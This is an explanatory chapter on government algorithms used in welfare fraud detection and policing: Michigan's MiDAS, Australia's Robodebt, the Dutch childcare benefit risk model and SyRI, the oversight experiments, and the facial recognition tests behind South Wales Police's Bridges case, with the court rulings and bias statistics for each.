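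Batchelder argued that the loss occurred when the agency issued the finding, so only the questionnaire counted as prior notice. Her view fits the facts better, because a right to appeal does little for someone whose letter went to an old address. But the majority also discounted the delivery failures because the plaintiffs had not shown that these two officials were responsible for them. In federal court, the plaintiffs had to prove what particular people had done. The Michigan ruling allows a claim against the state itself, which is much easier to pursue when many people each contributed a small part of the harm.

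In 2021, the trial judge let the claims against two vendors go forward. FAST Enterprises had built MiDAS by adapting its existing tax software. CSG Government Solutions had advised the agency and managed the project. Both companies argued that the agency had made the decisions. The judge held that a company can be liable for harm a state agency directly inflicts if the agency's actions were foreseeable.

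CSG had recommended averaging earnings when an employer did not respond and the claimant offered no credible information. It had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination". It helped draft the tender, which required software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". CSG also advised the agency to have examiners review the software's recommendations and to tell claimants that the questionnaire concerned fraud, but the agency did neither. Under CSG's plan, an examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval, which might have discouraged many from disagreeing.

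The judge acknowledged that FAST had a stronger case because the agency had supplied the logic trees. FAST said it had followed instructions in good faith. The judge replied that this defence protects people who rely on a law that later changes, whereas Michigan law already required the agency's representatives to examine claims. FAST had also promised in its contract that the letter templates would meet federal and state delivery requirements. That clause helped the plaintiffs link the company to the harm, which suggests that agencies should write such duties into their contracts.

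The judge did not find either company liable, and the claims were still pending in June 2023. A court could find it harder to apply this reasoning to a vendor that sells a finished product and has no part in how an agency uses it.

Michigan remained dependent on the system for years. In a response to auditors, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) complained that ageing technology and reliance on a vendor had limited its ability to make necessary changes to the software that applied its rules. The agency planned to replace the system, according to its *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023).

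### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's government made the same mistake on a larger scale with Robodebt, a scheme it ran from the mid-2010s until 2019. Officials took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared it with what they had declared while on benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. Averaging over a year distorts more than averaging over a quarter because it can assign pay to weeks many months before or after the person earned it. The government used Robodebt to raise debts rather than record fraud, but it also left people to prove the average wrong, often with payslips several years old.

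The scheme also had no legal basis. Social security law required officials to work out a person's earnings in each fortnight, which an average does not establish. The government conceded this in a Federal Court case in November 2019 and later refunded the debts based on averaging. A settlement in 2021 added A$112 million in compensation. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not comply with the law. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

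## Dutch risk scores for welfare and benefit fraud

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax administration used a model trained on past cases to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check by hand. An official examined every claim the model picked, so unlike the software in Michigan, the model never made a finding of fraud itself. Yet the tax administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021.

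Agencies that adopt an opaque tool often promise that a person will review its output. The Dutch case shows that this review offers little protection when the reviewer knows almost nothing about the tool. But the model caused only part of the harm. The rest came from a harsh law and from officials who searched for suspects by nationality without any model.

### How the model chose claims

Dutch parents who work or study can claim part of the cost of registered childcare from the state, which pays up to 96% for the poorest families and a third for the richest. About 583,000 households receive the benefit. The state pays in advance, based on what parents expect to earn and spend, and settles the account after the year ends, so a parent who estimates badly may have to repay a large sum. The tax administration's benefits office said it wanted the model to catch mistakes before the debts grew.

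The fullest account of the model is the finance ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). Staff began with a list of indicators, such as income, benefit debts, the number of children, whether the parent had a partner, and the distance between home and nursery. They then trained the model on thousands of claims that colleagues had already checked and marked correct or incorrect. The model gave the most weight to the indicators that best separated the two groups. It might find, for example, that mistakes were more common when the nursery was over 10 kilometres from home. Staff retrained it with new cases over the years, so the weights changed and some indicators dropped out.

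Every month the model gave each new or changed claim a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) investigated the model and reported in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (July 2020) that staff received the 100 highest-scoring claims. The ministry says the number of claims sent to staff varied with how many staff were free.

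The official who received a claim did not know its score or why the model had picked it. They compared the claim with the legal requirements and asked the parent for documents if something looked wrong. The office held back money during this check, so a new claimant could wait several months for a first payment. Existing claimants kept their old benefit but did not get any increase they had asked for, according to the Ministerie van Financiën. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the effect more severely, as a suspension of payments. Parents could lose benefits they were entitled to if the documents did not arrive or the office failed to record them properly.

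Such mistakes probably damaged the model as well, because its training data included the results of these checks. A claim marked incorrect because of a missing payslip would have trained the model to flag people who struggle with paperwork, whether or not they were entitled to the money. Staff also checked some randomly selected claims and used those in training. The IRS relies on the same method to keep a model from learning only from cases it selected. However, random selection does not correct wrong labels, because an office that loses a payslip will record an error regardless of how it chose the file.

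### A scorecard that officials never saw

The model was interpretable, although Amnesty International calls it a black box and it was one for the officials who handled its output. The data protection authority obtained eight scorecards from the benefits office, dated between March 2016 and April 2019. Each listed the indicators and the points for each possible answer, and the model added up the points. The SEC's technologists could have built a shorter model of this kind for investment advisers. An official with the scorecard and the claim could have worked out which answers had raised the score.

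The tool was therefore opaque to its users mainly because the office did not show them how it worked. There is a good reason to hide a score, since officials cannot defer to a score they don't know. But staff on the supervision team presumably knew that claims reached them because something looked wrong, so hiding the details left them with a suspicion they had no way to test.

In November 2021 the state secretary, Alexandra van Huffelen, told parliament that she could not share the model itself because it was software that nobody could easily convert into readable documents. She attached more than 70 documents and offered a technical briefing. The authority already had the scorecards, which were readable and contained the most important part of the model.

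The office had not documented any training of the model before March 2016, so the authority could not confirm how the model had worked in its first three years. The office scrapped the model for good in July 2020 because it had never properly described the privacy risks in the assessment that EU data protection law requires. Managers approved that assessment in March 2021, 16 months after staff had last used the model.

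### The nationality indicator

One indicator recorded whether the claimant was a Dutch citizen. The ministry gives two reasons for including it. A criminal group had recently brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses and had collected benefits in their names. Staff also said that claimants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. Dutch citizens who held a second nationality counted as Dutch. Not being Dutch raised the score, though never by enough on its own to trigger a check.

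The May 2018 scorecard gave 8 points for one answer to the nationality question and −1 for the other. Records with a missing or unknown answer also received 8. If more points meant more risk, as the authority's description suggests, the model scored people with no recorded nationality as foreigners.

The authority ruled the indicator unlawful. The model gave a Swedish parent registered with a Dutch municipality a higher score than a Dutch parent, although both had the same right to the benefit. Nationality matters to a claim because a foreign parent must be living in the Netherlands lawfully, but the office could have asked whether the claimant was Dutch, an EU citizen registered with a municipality, or the holder of a valid residence permit. The authority held that using nationality alone was unnecessary and discriminatory because this question would have been more accurate and less intrusive.

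It did not find race discrimination, because it could not establish that the office had intended to sort people by ethnicity or could have foreseen that result. Amnesty International called the model racial profiling, arguing that nationality is one component of ethnicity. The government replied that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. That reply is weak, since a person's nationality affected their score.

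The indicator became less useful for predicting errors as staff retrained the model on more correct claims from foreign parents. The office dropped it from the childcare model in October 2018, after five years, because it had stopped working, not because it was illegal. If foreign parents had continued to make more mistakes, retraining would have kept the indicator in the model.

Two outside bodies might have stopped it sooner. The deputy national ombudsman questioned the indicator in 2013 but, after hearing the office's explanation, concluded that the rules were not discriminatory by design, although they could be in practice. In July 2017 the tax administration told the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select claimants for extra checks. The director of the benefits office corrected that statement in April 2019. The authority learned that the answer was wrong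 only after it had visited the office and seen the systems.

The office regularly evaluated the model, but only for how it worked technically, how staff handled the cases and how much money it brought in. Until late 2019 nobody seriously examined whom it selected. That year the office described the 1,000 highest-scoring childcare claims to an advisory committee. City residents, people without Dutch nationality, single parents and families with incomes under €20,000 were overrepresented. The ministry attributes part of this to low earners receiving the largest benefits, but accepts that it cannot rule out bias. An annual count of who was on the list would have raised the question of bias much earlier.

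### How much of the harm came from the model

Small errors ruined parents mainly because of the law, or the tax administration's rigid reading of it. Suppose a parent has childcare costs of €15,000 and the state covers 96%, or €14,400, but the parent pays only €500 of the remaining €600. A proportionate rule would treat the costs as €14,900 and recover €96. The tax administration could reclaim the whole €14,400, which is 150 times as much. A missing signature on the childcare contract could have the same result. A rich family that made the same mistake with the same costs would have to repay about €5,000, because it had received less.

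Other rules then made the debt harder to pay. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000, the tax administration assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent lost the right to repay in instalments. Officials also had a motive to be strict, because the tax administration had to recover enough money from suspected fraudsters to cover the cost of its new detection methods, according to Amnesty International. As in Michigan, the money recovered could make a failing system look successful.

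Officials also profiled people without the model. In a request form from July 2013, they asked for a monthly count of benefit applicants by nationality, to spot any sudden increase. When staff suspected a childcare provider of organised fraud, they checked whether its customers shared a nationality. In one case, an alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality led officials to retrieve the data of all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Their own analysis found no link between nationality and abuse. The authority held that these searches were also unlawful and discriminatory, and it judged the searches for a single nationality by a stricter standard than it applied to the model.

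A rough calculation suggests that, even if the office mistreated every family the model selected, those families would make up less than a fifth of the 42,000 or so parents who had come forward as victims by June 2021. The model ran for about 79 months, and at 100 claims a month it would have sent officials about 7,900 files. The estimate could be well out in either direction, since the monthly number varied and not everyone who came forward was necessarily a victim. But it agrees with Amnesty International, which does not claim that all the harm came from the model.

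The model still mattered, because it disproportionately selected the people whom a check could harm most. Low-income families received the largest benefits, so they could end up with the largest debts, and they were more likely to get high risk scores. A more accurate model would have sent fewer correct claims to officials, but it would not have helped a parent who really had paid €100 too little.

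The data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million over its handling of childcare claimants' nationality. The authority's investigation found that the model had never used dual nationality, although the administration had stored it unnecessarily and may have used it in manual searches. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022) nevertheless describes the fine as a penalty for treating dual nationality as a risk. It also reports a second, larger fine for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

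The government promised wrongly accused parents at least €30,000 each, and it could identify what it had done to them. In another Dutch case, the state refused to tell even the judges how its tool worked.

### SyRI and the secret risk model

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, let public bodies combine their records to find people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, the government ran pilot projects for nearly a decade without a specific legal basis. Parliament then approved a law for the system in 2014 without meaningful debate, despite harsh criticism from the data protection authority.

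Under that law, bodies such as a municipality, a benefit agency and the tax administration could ask the social affairs minister to approve a joint project. They could draw on 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, property, debts, benefits and past penalties. A separate organisation replaced people's names with codes, linked the records and compared them with a risk model. It then restored the names of those who matched and sent their records to government analysts, who decided which people merited a risk report. A report could lead to an investigation and stayed on a register for up to two years, but nobody had to tell the person about it.

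Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers sued the state over SyRI. The state did not disclose the risk model, its indicators or how it combined them, arguing that people could use the information to avoid detection. The plaintiffs believed that SyRI could search for new patterns and learn from data, while the state said that it only compared records with fixed indicators. The judges could not tell who was right because the state gave them no way to check. A case summary from the University of Antwerp describes SyRI as a machine-learning system, but the court did not establish that.

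In February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled against the state, finding that the SyRI legislation breached the European Convention on Human Rights (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). Article 8 of the convention protects private life, and a government may interfere with it to fight fraud only if the interference is necessary and proportionate. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that new technology could help. But they found that the law did not strike a fair balance because it was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", in the translation by Bouter (2020), who blogs about Dutch law.

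Several gaps led them to that conclusion. People could not find out how the system had used their data, so they could not dispute a report. The law did not require an independent body to review each project before it began. The government had also used SyRI only in what it called problem neighbourhoods, and without access to the indicators, nobody could tell whether this was sensible targeting or built in a bias against poor people and immigrants.

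The court ruled that the state could not use a system like SyRI under a law that left no way of knowing whether it was accurate or discriminatory. It did not find that SyRI was either inaccurate or discriminatory. In the Michelin case, by contrast, the European Commission at first withheld its evidence from the company but explained it once the company went to court, so the judges could weigh it. Secrecy towards suspects can be justified, as the SEC's worries about evasion show, but the Dutch state extended that secrecy to the court, which left the judges little basis for accepting its assurances.

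The state did not appeal, but Bouter calls the victory a sham in practice. The ruling leaves room for a similar system under a new law with better safeguards.

### AERIUS and the duty to publish

Dutch courts had already dealt with government software that outsiders could not check, in a dispute about nitrogen pollution. Farms, roads and factories emit nitrogen compounds that damage protected nature areas, and the government used a program called AERIUS to calculate how much a project would add and whether it could have a permit. Environmental groups that objected to a permit had to dispute the program's output.

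In May 2017 the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for most disputes with government, held that citizens are in an unequal position when they cannot see how a program reached a decision, because they cannot effectively contest the result. The responsible ministers therefore had to publish, in full and in good time, the choices behind the software and the data and assumptions it used. The information had to be in a form that outsiders could use, and ministers had to provide it without waiting for a request.

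The Council repeated the duty in July 2018 in a case about a new motorway link near Rotterdam. The following month the Dutch Supreme Court, which hears tax cases, applied a similar rule to the computer models that municipalities often use to value houses for tax purposes. It held that an owner who wants to check a valuation must be able to see and test the choices, data and assumptions behind it, even if the model produced only part of the decision. This rule is somewhat narrower than the Council's, because the owner first has to raise the matter.

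The disclosure duty works well for a program like AERIUS, which applies published formulas to known inputs. An opponent with the inputs and formulas can rerun the calculation and show, for example, that the traffic figures are out of date. The duty works less well for a model whose reasoning is too complex to follow, because publishing thousands of weights would meet the wording of the rule without explaining the model's results.

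The childcare benefits model falls on the easier side of that line, since its scorecard would have fitted on a few pages. Yet the benefits office kept using the model for two and a half years after the AERIUS ruling without publishing anything of the kind. The disclosure duty applies to decisions, and the model only selected files. Parents received their decisions from an official and had no reason to suspect that a model was involved, so nothing prompted them to make a request or sue. Enforcement bodies use these tools most often for selection, where the duty is hardest to invoke.

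### Whether officials follow the machine

Researchers have long documented automation bias among pilots and other operators of automated equipment, but public officials have different habits and incentives. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this bias in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*.

Participants had to make a decision about schoolteachers' employment. They saw a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly, along with information that conflicted with it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. If people trust machines too much, the first group should have followed the prediction more often.

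| Study | Participants | More deference to an algorithm than to an expert? | More deference when the advice matched a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | No evidence | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 | No evidence | Yes, for both kinds of adviser |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No evidence | No evidence |

In the second study, the researchers varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's group, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. This is worrying for human review because reviewers may correct a tool's errors for some people but not for others. The civil servants in the third study did not show the pattern. They took part shortly after the childcare scandal, and the researchers suspect that it had made them more alert to discrimination, in which case their alertness may fade.

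These results do not show that officials are good at resisting bad advice. The experiments compared an algorithm with a human expert, so participants could have relied too heavily on both without any difference appearing. The experiments could also have missed small differences. If participants were split into two equal groups, the margin of error on the difference would be about 8 percentage points for the 605 people in the first study and about 5 for the 1,345 civil servants. Participants were also given the contrary evidence, whereas Dutch benefit officials had to get it from parents who might not know what was needed.

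Evidence from real work suggests that other information about a case can help staff notice wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied staff who screened calls to a child abuse hotline in the United States. A technical fault had caused their risk tool to display some wrong scores. The staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the call itself and the family's records.

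Experiments published in 2025 are less encouraging. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair. Participants followed the discriminatory advice as often as the fair advice, so their review did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness. The study did not involve enforcement officials, but officials who have to recover enough money to cover their costs are in a similar position.

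A second experiment from that year, *Bias in the Loop* by Jacob Beck and colleagues, had about 2,800 people check an AI system's suggestions. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they rejected a suggestion accepted more wrong ones. People who distrusted AI caught more errors. Agencies can easily create the same problem by accident, because even a conscientious official will accept more flags if accepting one takes a single click and dismissing one requires a memo.

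### Green's case against relying on human review

Ben Green, a US researcher on algorithms and government, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such findings undermine the whole approach of requiring people to oversee government algorithms. He examined 41 policies that take this approach. Some ban fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human involvement. All rest on the assumption that people can spot a tool's mistakes.

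Green argues that people cannot do the job the policies give them, because studies show that they struggle to judge how good an algorithm's advice is, follow bad advice and reject good advice, and often bring in biases of their own. Green also argues that the policies make tools look safe, which lets agencies adopt ones they should have rejected. The policies also shift blame to the official who approved an output, even when the error came from the people who bought or designed the tool.

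Simple arithmetic strongly supports the first step. In the earlier example, a tool flags 9,000 violators and 49,500 innocent firms. If reviewers kept every correct flag and caught half of the wrong ones, which would be a good performance by the standard of these experiments, 24,750 innocent firms would still be flagged, and about 73% of the remaining flags would be wrong. For nine flags in ten to be right, reviewers would have to catch 98% of the errors. They could do that only by properly investigating each firm, in which case the safeguard would be the investigation rather than the review.

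EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority held that this rule did not apply to the childcare model because an official reviewed each claim, even though these officials did not know the score or the reason for it. Later court decisions elsewhere in Europe have cast doubt on that view, and in 2024 the state's lawyers advised the finance ministry that automated risk selection probably does fall under the rule.

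Before using a tool, an agency would have to show under Green's proposal that it suits the decision and produce evidence that the planned human review works. The public and its representatives would then have to approve it. This would have caught the childcare model's main faults, since nobody could have shown that review worked when reviewers had no information. The process would also be slow, and an agency might respond by keeping an older, untested method that is just as flawed. Officials make mistakes without software too, as those who searched for Ghanaian parents did, and Green's test would be lopsided if it applied only to software.

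*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, sets out four conditions for oversight to work. The overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to act on it, and the right intentions. The hotline staff met the first two. The Dutch officials could reject a flag, but they lacked the information, and the pressure to recover money worked against good intentions. This does not refute Green, since an agency would still need to test whether its reviewers meet the conditions. It could, for example, slip some files with known answers into their normal work and count how many wrong flags they catch.

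In 2021 the benefits office tested a replacement system on 500 claims for rent benefit. Staff discarded the old training examples and chose fixed indicators from experience, without variable weights. One was a rent that changed three times in quick succession, which may mean the tenant does not know which figure to enter. The official knows why the system picked the claim and tells the claimant, so both have something specific to check and a mistaken flag should be easy to clear up. But fixed indicators catch only the errors staff already know about. A tenant who enters the wrong rent once and never changes it would not trigger this one, so the office would still need some random checks.

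## Facial recognition by South Wales Police

The Dutch benefits office had a readable scorecard but did not show it to the officials who checked claims. South Wales Police had nothing similar for its facial recognition software, because the manufacturer kept the training data confidential. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached equality law by never checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer's secrecy did not excuse the force, which could have arranged an independent test.

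### From a face in the crowd to an alert

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with photographs on a watchlist of people the police want to find. The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) describes how the force used it on about 50 occasions between May 2017 and April 2019. The software, NeoFace Watch, came from the Japanese company NEC. Most watchlists held 400 to 800 people, mainly from custody photographs, and the cameras may have scanned about 500,000 faces.

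The software finds each face in the video, converts its features into numbers and compares them with the numbers for every photograph on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score. If a score reaches a set threshold, the system alerts an officer, who looks at the two pictures. If the officer thinks they show the same person, nearby colleagues may stop and sometimes arrest that person. If there is no match, the system deletes the scan at once.

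The manufacturer usually suggests a threshold, but the police can change it. A lower threshold catches more wanted people but produces more false positives. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports measurements of this trade-off made in 2022 by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, for a later version of NeoFace. The table applies these results to a watchlist of 10,000 photographs and a crowd of 38,000, the estimated number on the busiest day of the test, assuming that 20 people in the crowd are on the watchlist.

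| Threshold | Wanted people recognised | Other passers-by falsely matched | Wanted people found, out of 20 | False alerts that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 0.065% | 19 | 25 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.027% | 18 | 10 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.014% | 17 | 5 |
| 0.62 | 82% | under 0.004% | 16 | fewer than 2 |
| 0.64 | 79% | under 0.004% | 16 | fewer than 2 |

Raising the threshold from 0.56 to 0.60 means the system misses about two more wanted people but wrongly flags about 20 fewer others. The share of correct alerts rises from 43% to about 75%.

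False alerts also rise roughly in proportion to the size of the watchlist, because the software compares each face with every photograph on it. A threshold that works well in Cardiff, where a typical watchlist has about 1,000 images, may produce too many false alerts in London, where lists have approached 10,000.

### Edward Bridges's challenge

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who lives in Cardiff, said the police had captured him on camera twice, in a busy shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. The force had deleted its scans and could not check, so it accepted his account. On the first occasion, the software produced ten alerts, eight of them correct, and the police made two arrests.

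Bridges lost in the High Court in 2019 but won on three of his five grounds in the Court of Appeal. Tomlinson (2020), in *Use of automatic facial recognition technology unlawful*, calls the case the first successful legal challenge to the technology.

### The duty to find out

The "public sector equality duty" in the Equality Act 2010 requires British public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination when they make decisions. The duty grew out of the 1999 report of the Stephen Lawrence Inquiry, which found institutional racism in the police. It applies to the process of making a decision rather than the outcome, so Bridges did not have to prove that NeoFace was biased, and he did not claim that it was. A body cannot delegate the duty, which lasts as long as the policy does. If the body lacks relevant information, it must take reasonable steps to get it.

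The force's initial equality assessment, in April 2017, raised no concerns. The High Court thought that was enough, because nobody had produced firm evidence that this software was biased. The Court of Appeal disagreed, reasoning that the equality duty exists so that public bodies look for problems they might otherwise miss.

Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, testified that a system can make more errors with groups that are poorly represented in its training data. He said that the force did not seem to know what data NEC had used, so it could not easily tell whether NeoFace was biased. Another witness, Paul Roberts of NEC, replied that the exact make-up of the data was commercially sensitive, but said it contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. Jain did not think this ruled out bias.

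The judges declined to choose between the two. They noted that the force had obtained Roberts's statement only to answer the lawsuit. They accepted that NEC's confidentiality might be understandable, but held that it did not enable the force to meet its own duty.

The force also relied on a review of 290 alerts by one of its officers, Dominic Edgell. Of these, 82 were right and 208 wrong. White people accounted for 98% of the right alerts and 98.5% of the wrong ones, and Edgell saw no sign of bias. But he did not know who had walked past without causing an alert, and the court held that nobody could check for bias without that information.

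The number of false alerts alone cannot show whether the system was biased, because the false alert rate also depends on how many people of each group walked past the cameras. About 205 of the false alerts involved white people and three involved others. If 100,000 people had walked past and 95% of them were white, the rate would be 0.22% for white people and 0.06% for everyone else. If 99.5% were white, the rates would be 0.21% and 0.6%, and the apparent bias would be reversed. The force could not recover how many people of each group had walked past, because it had deleted the scans to protect people's privacy.

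Edgell's figures for sex have the same flaw. Of the alerts for women, 82% were wrong, compared with 66% of those for men. That gap could reflect a bias, or there could have been fewer wanted women in the crowd to produce correct alerts. A number of the false alerts for women also came from two people whose features resembled many others'.

The force's last defence was that an officer checked every match. The judges said that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying strangers, and that this check did not show the force whether the software was biased. The check would not remove a bias either. If officers caught nine in ten false alerts for every group, a group with five times as many false alerts would still have five times as many mistaken stops.

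The judges would have accepted an effort by the force to satisfy itself, "either directly or by way of independent verification", that the software did not have an unacceptable bias. They neither required NEC to disclose its data nor found that the software was biased. They also did not say how much bias is unacceptable or how large a test must be, which leaves the police a lot of discretion. Since 2013, a government code on surveillance cameras had included guidance to forces that facial recognition should be "suitably validated", but not how to validate it.

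### Who could be on the list, and where

The force lost on two other grounds. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Dutch judges applied to SyRI, also requires any interference with private life to have a clear enough basis in law. The Court of Appeal found that the force's policies left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. One document allowed the force to include people "where intelligence is required", which could cover anyone who interested the police. Another listed the kinds of events where the force had used the cameras, but set no limits on where it could use them. The judges suggested that clear rules on who could be on the watchlist might largely settle where the cameras could be used, because the police would use them where they had reason to expect those people.

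The force's data protection impact assessment failed as a consequence. The force had assumed that the cameras complied with Article 8, so it did not properly assess the risks or explain how it would deal with them.

The force won on the other two grounds. Bridges argued that using the cameras was disproportionate if the court counted the effect on everyone in the crowd. The judges held that the effect on each person was negligible, and that it did not become weightier because many people shared it. This is reasonable for scans that the system deletes almost immediately, but less convincing for false alerts, which affect particular people and may lead to a stop. Bridges also criticised the force's policy document on sensitive data, but the law requiring one took effect after both incidents. The data protection regulator had considered the document just about adequate, and the force had since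 revised it.

The court's only remedy was a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully. The court did not bar the force from using facial recognition under better rules.

### Testing with known faces

South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police then commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the software. In July and August 2022, 405 people, mostly extras from acting agencies along with some police cadets, walked past the cameras during five real police operations. Staff scanned a barcode on each person's badge after every pass, so the testers, unlike Edgell, knew who had walked past without causing an alert.

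The laboratory later ran the recorded video against two lists. One included the participants' own photographs, to show how often the software missed someone it should have recognised. The other held about 178,000 custody photographs of other people, so any match was false. It had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women, and its length made rare errors common enough to count. The laboratory divided the false match rate by 17.8 to estimate the rate for a list of 10,000.

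The software recognised 91% of Asian participants, 89% of white participants and 86% of Black participants at the manufacturer's default threshold of 0.60, with adjusted face-detection settings. The rate for Black women was 83%, against 90% for the other groups. Mansfield did not count these differences as statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain them, though the difference for Black women fell just short of the usual cut-off. The rate for people under 21 was significantly lower, at 84%, but most of them attended on the busiest day, when taller people often hid them from the camera.

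Race made more difference to false matches. About 4,000 passes produced these results against the long list:

| Threshold | Asian people falsely matched | Black people falsely matched | White people falsely matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| 0.58 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of passes | 26% | 29% | 45% |

The laboratory found a significant racial imbalance at thresholds below 0.60 and none at 0.60 or above. It recommended that police use 0.60 or higher where they can. For a list of 1,000, it expected the differences to matter little even at 0.56.

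The finding that 0.60 is fair is based on only six people. If every pass had been equally likely to cause a false match, the chance that none of the six was white would be 0.55⁶, or about 3%. Such a result can occur by luck when testers compare several groups, but it hardly establishes equal treatment. The laboratory also treated a system as fair if any difference between groups was not statistically significant. A system would meet that standard more easily in a smaller test, which would have less power to detect a difference.

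False matches could still happen at a threshold of 0.64, even though the test found none. If the 4,000 passes had been independent, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 4,000, which shrinks to about 0.004% for a watchlist of 10,000. The passes were not independent, because each participant made about ten.

Police and campaigners both found support in the study. In its summary, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser stresses that the software shows no significant difference between groups at some settings. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) said the study confirmed race and sex biases, which police could reduce by changing their settings. The campaigners were right about race at low thresholds. The evidence on sex was weaker, since the software falsely matched 16 women and 17 men at a threshold of 0.56.

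The police also reported no variation between groups in retrospective searches, which compare a still picture of an unknown person with stored photographs. In the test, the software ranked the right person first every time, but this result covers only searches for people whose photographs were in the database. Police often do not know whether a suspect is in the database, and if the suspect is not, every candidate the software returns is wrong. When the laboratory searched for participants without their own photographs in the database, 17 of them scored at least 0.56 against someone else's photograph, and 11 of the 17 were Black.

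### The national police database

Such searches are the main problem with a different tool, which police across the UK use on the Police National Database. The database has offered facial searches since 2013. Police run about 25,000 of them a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the tool's software, which Cognitec makes. The Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, commissioned the tests in late 2023 and published the results in December 2025.

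The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the tests, which reused the photographs from 2022. The false matches in this table come from 3,914 searches for people who were not in a database of about 180,000 images. Cognitec and NEC use different scoring scales, so their thresholds are not comparable.

| Threshold | Right person found, if in the database | False match, white people | False match, Asian people | False match, Black people | False match, Black women |
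|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate for Black people was over 100 times the rate for white people. The exact ratio is unreliable because the white figure reflects perhaps one search, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so a test that divided people only by race or only by sex would have hidden the worst result.

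Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches, but the software then missed the right person in 13% of searches for Black people, 9% for white people and 2% for Asian people. No threshold in the table gave every group the same rates of both false matches and missed matches.

A false match in a retrospective search mostly affects the person wrongly listed as a candidate, whom the police may then treat as a potential suspect. Police take the photographs in the database on arrest, before any court has decided whether the person did anything wrong. The laboratory estimated who would wrongly come top of the candidate lists if police searched for people in proportion to arrests, at a threshold of 0.70. Asian men make up about 7% of the arrests it used but would be 27% of the wrong top candidates. For Black women the figures are 1% and 9%, and for white men 69% and 29%. The test database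 held equal numbers from each group, so the shares would differ with the real one.

The Home Office said that "in a limited set of circumstances" the tool was more likely to wrongly include some groups. It did not name the threshold that police use, but said that the tool finds a person who is in the database over 99% of the time, which suggests a threshold of 0.80 or lower. The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test database, which creates more chances of a false match, so wrong candidates are probably much more common in practice than in the table.

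Police chiefs responded by reissuing training and guidance and updating their equality assessments. The Home Office bought a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia, and planned to trial it in early 2026. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia tests says that the algorithm has settings with high accuracy and no significant variation between groups, and that officials will monitor it in use.

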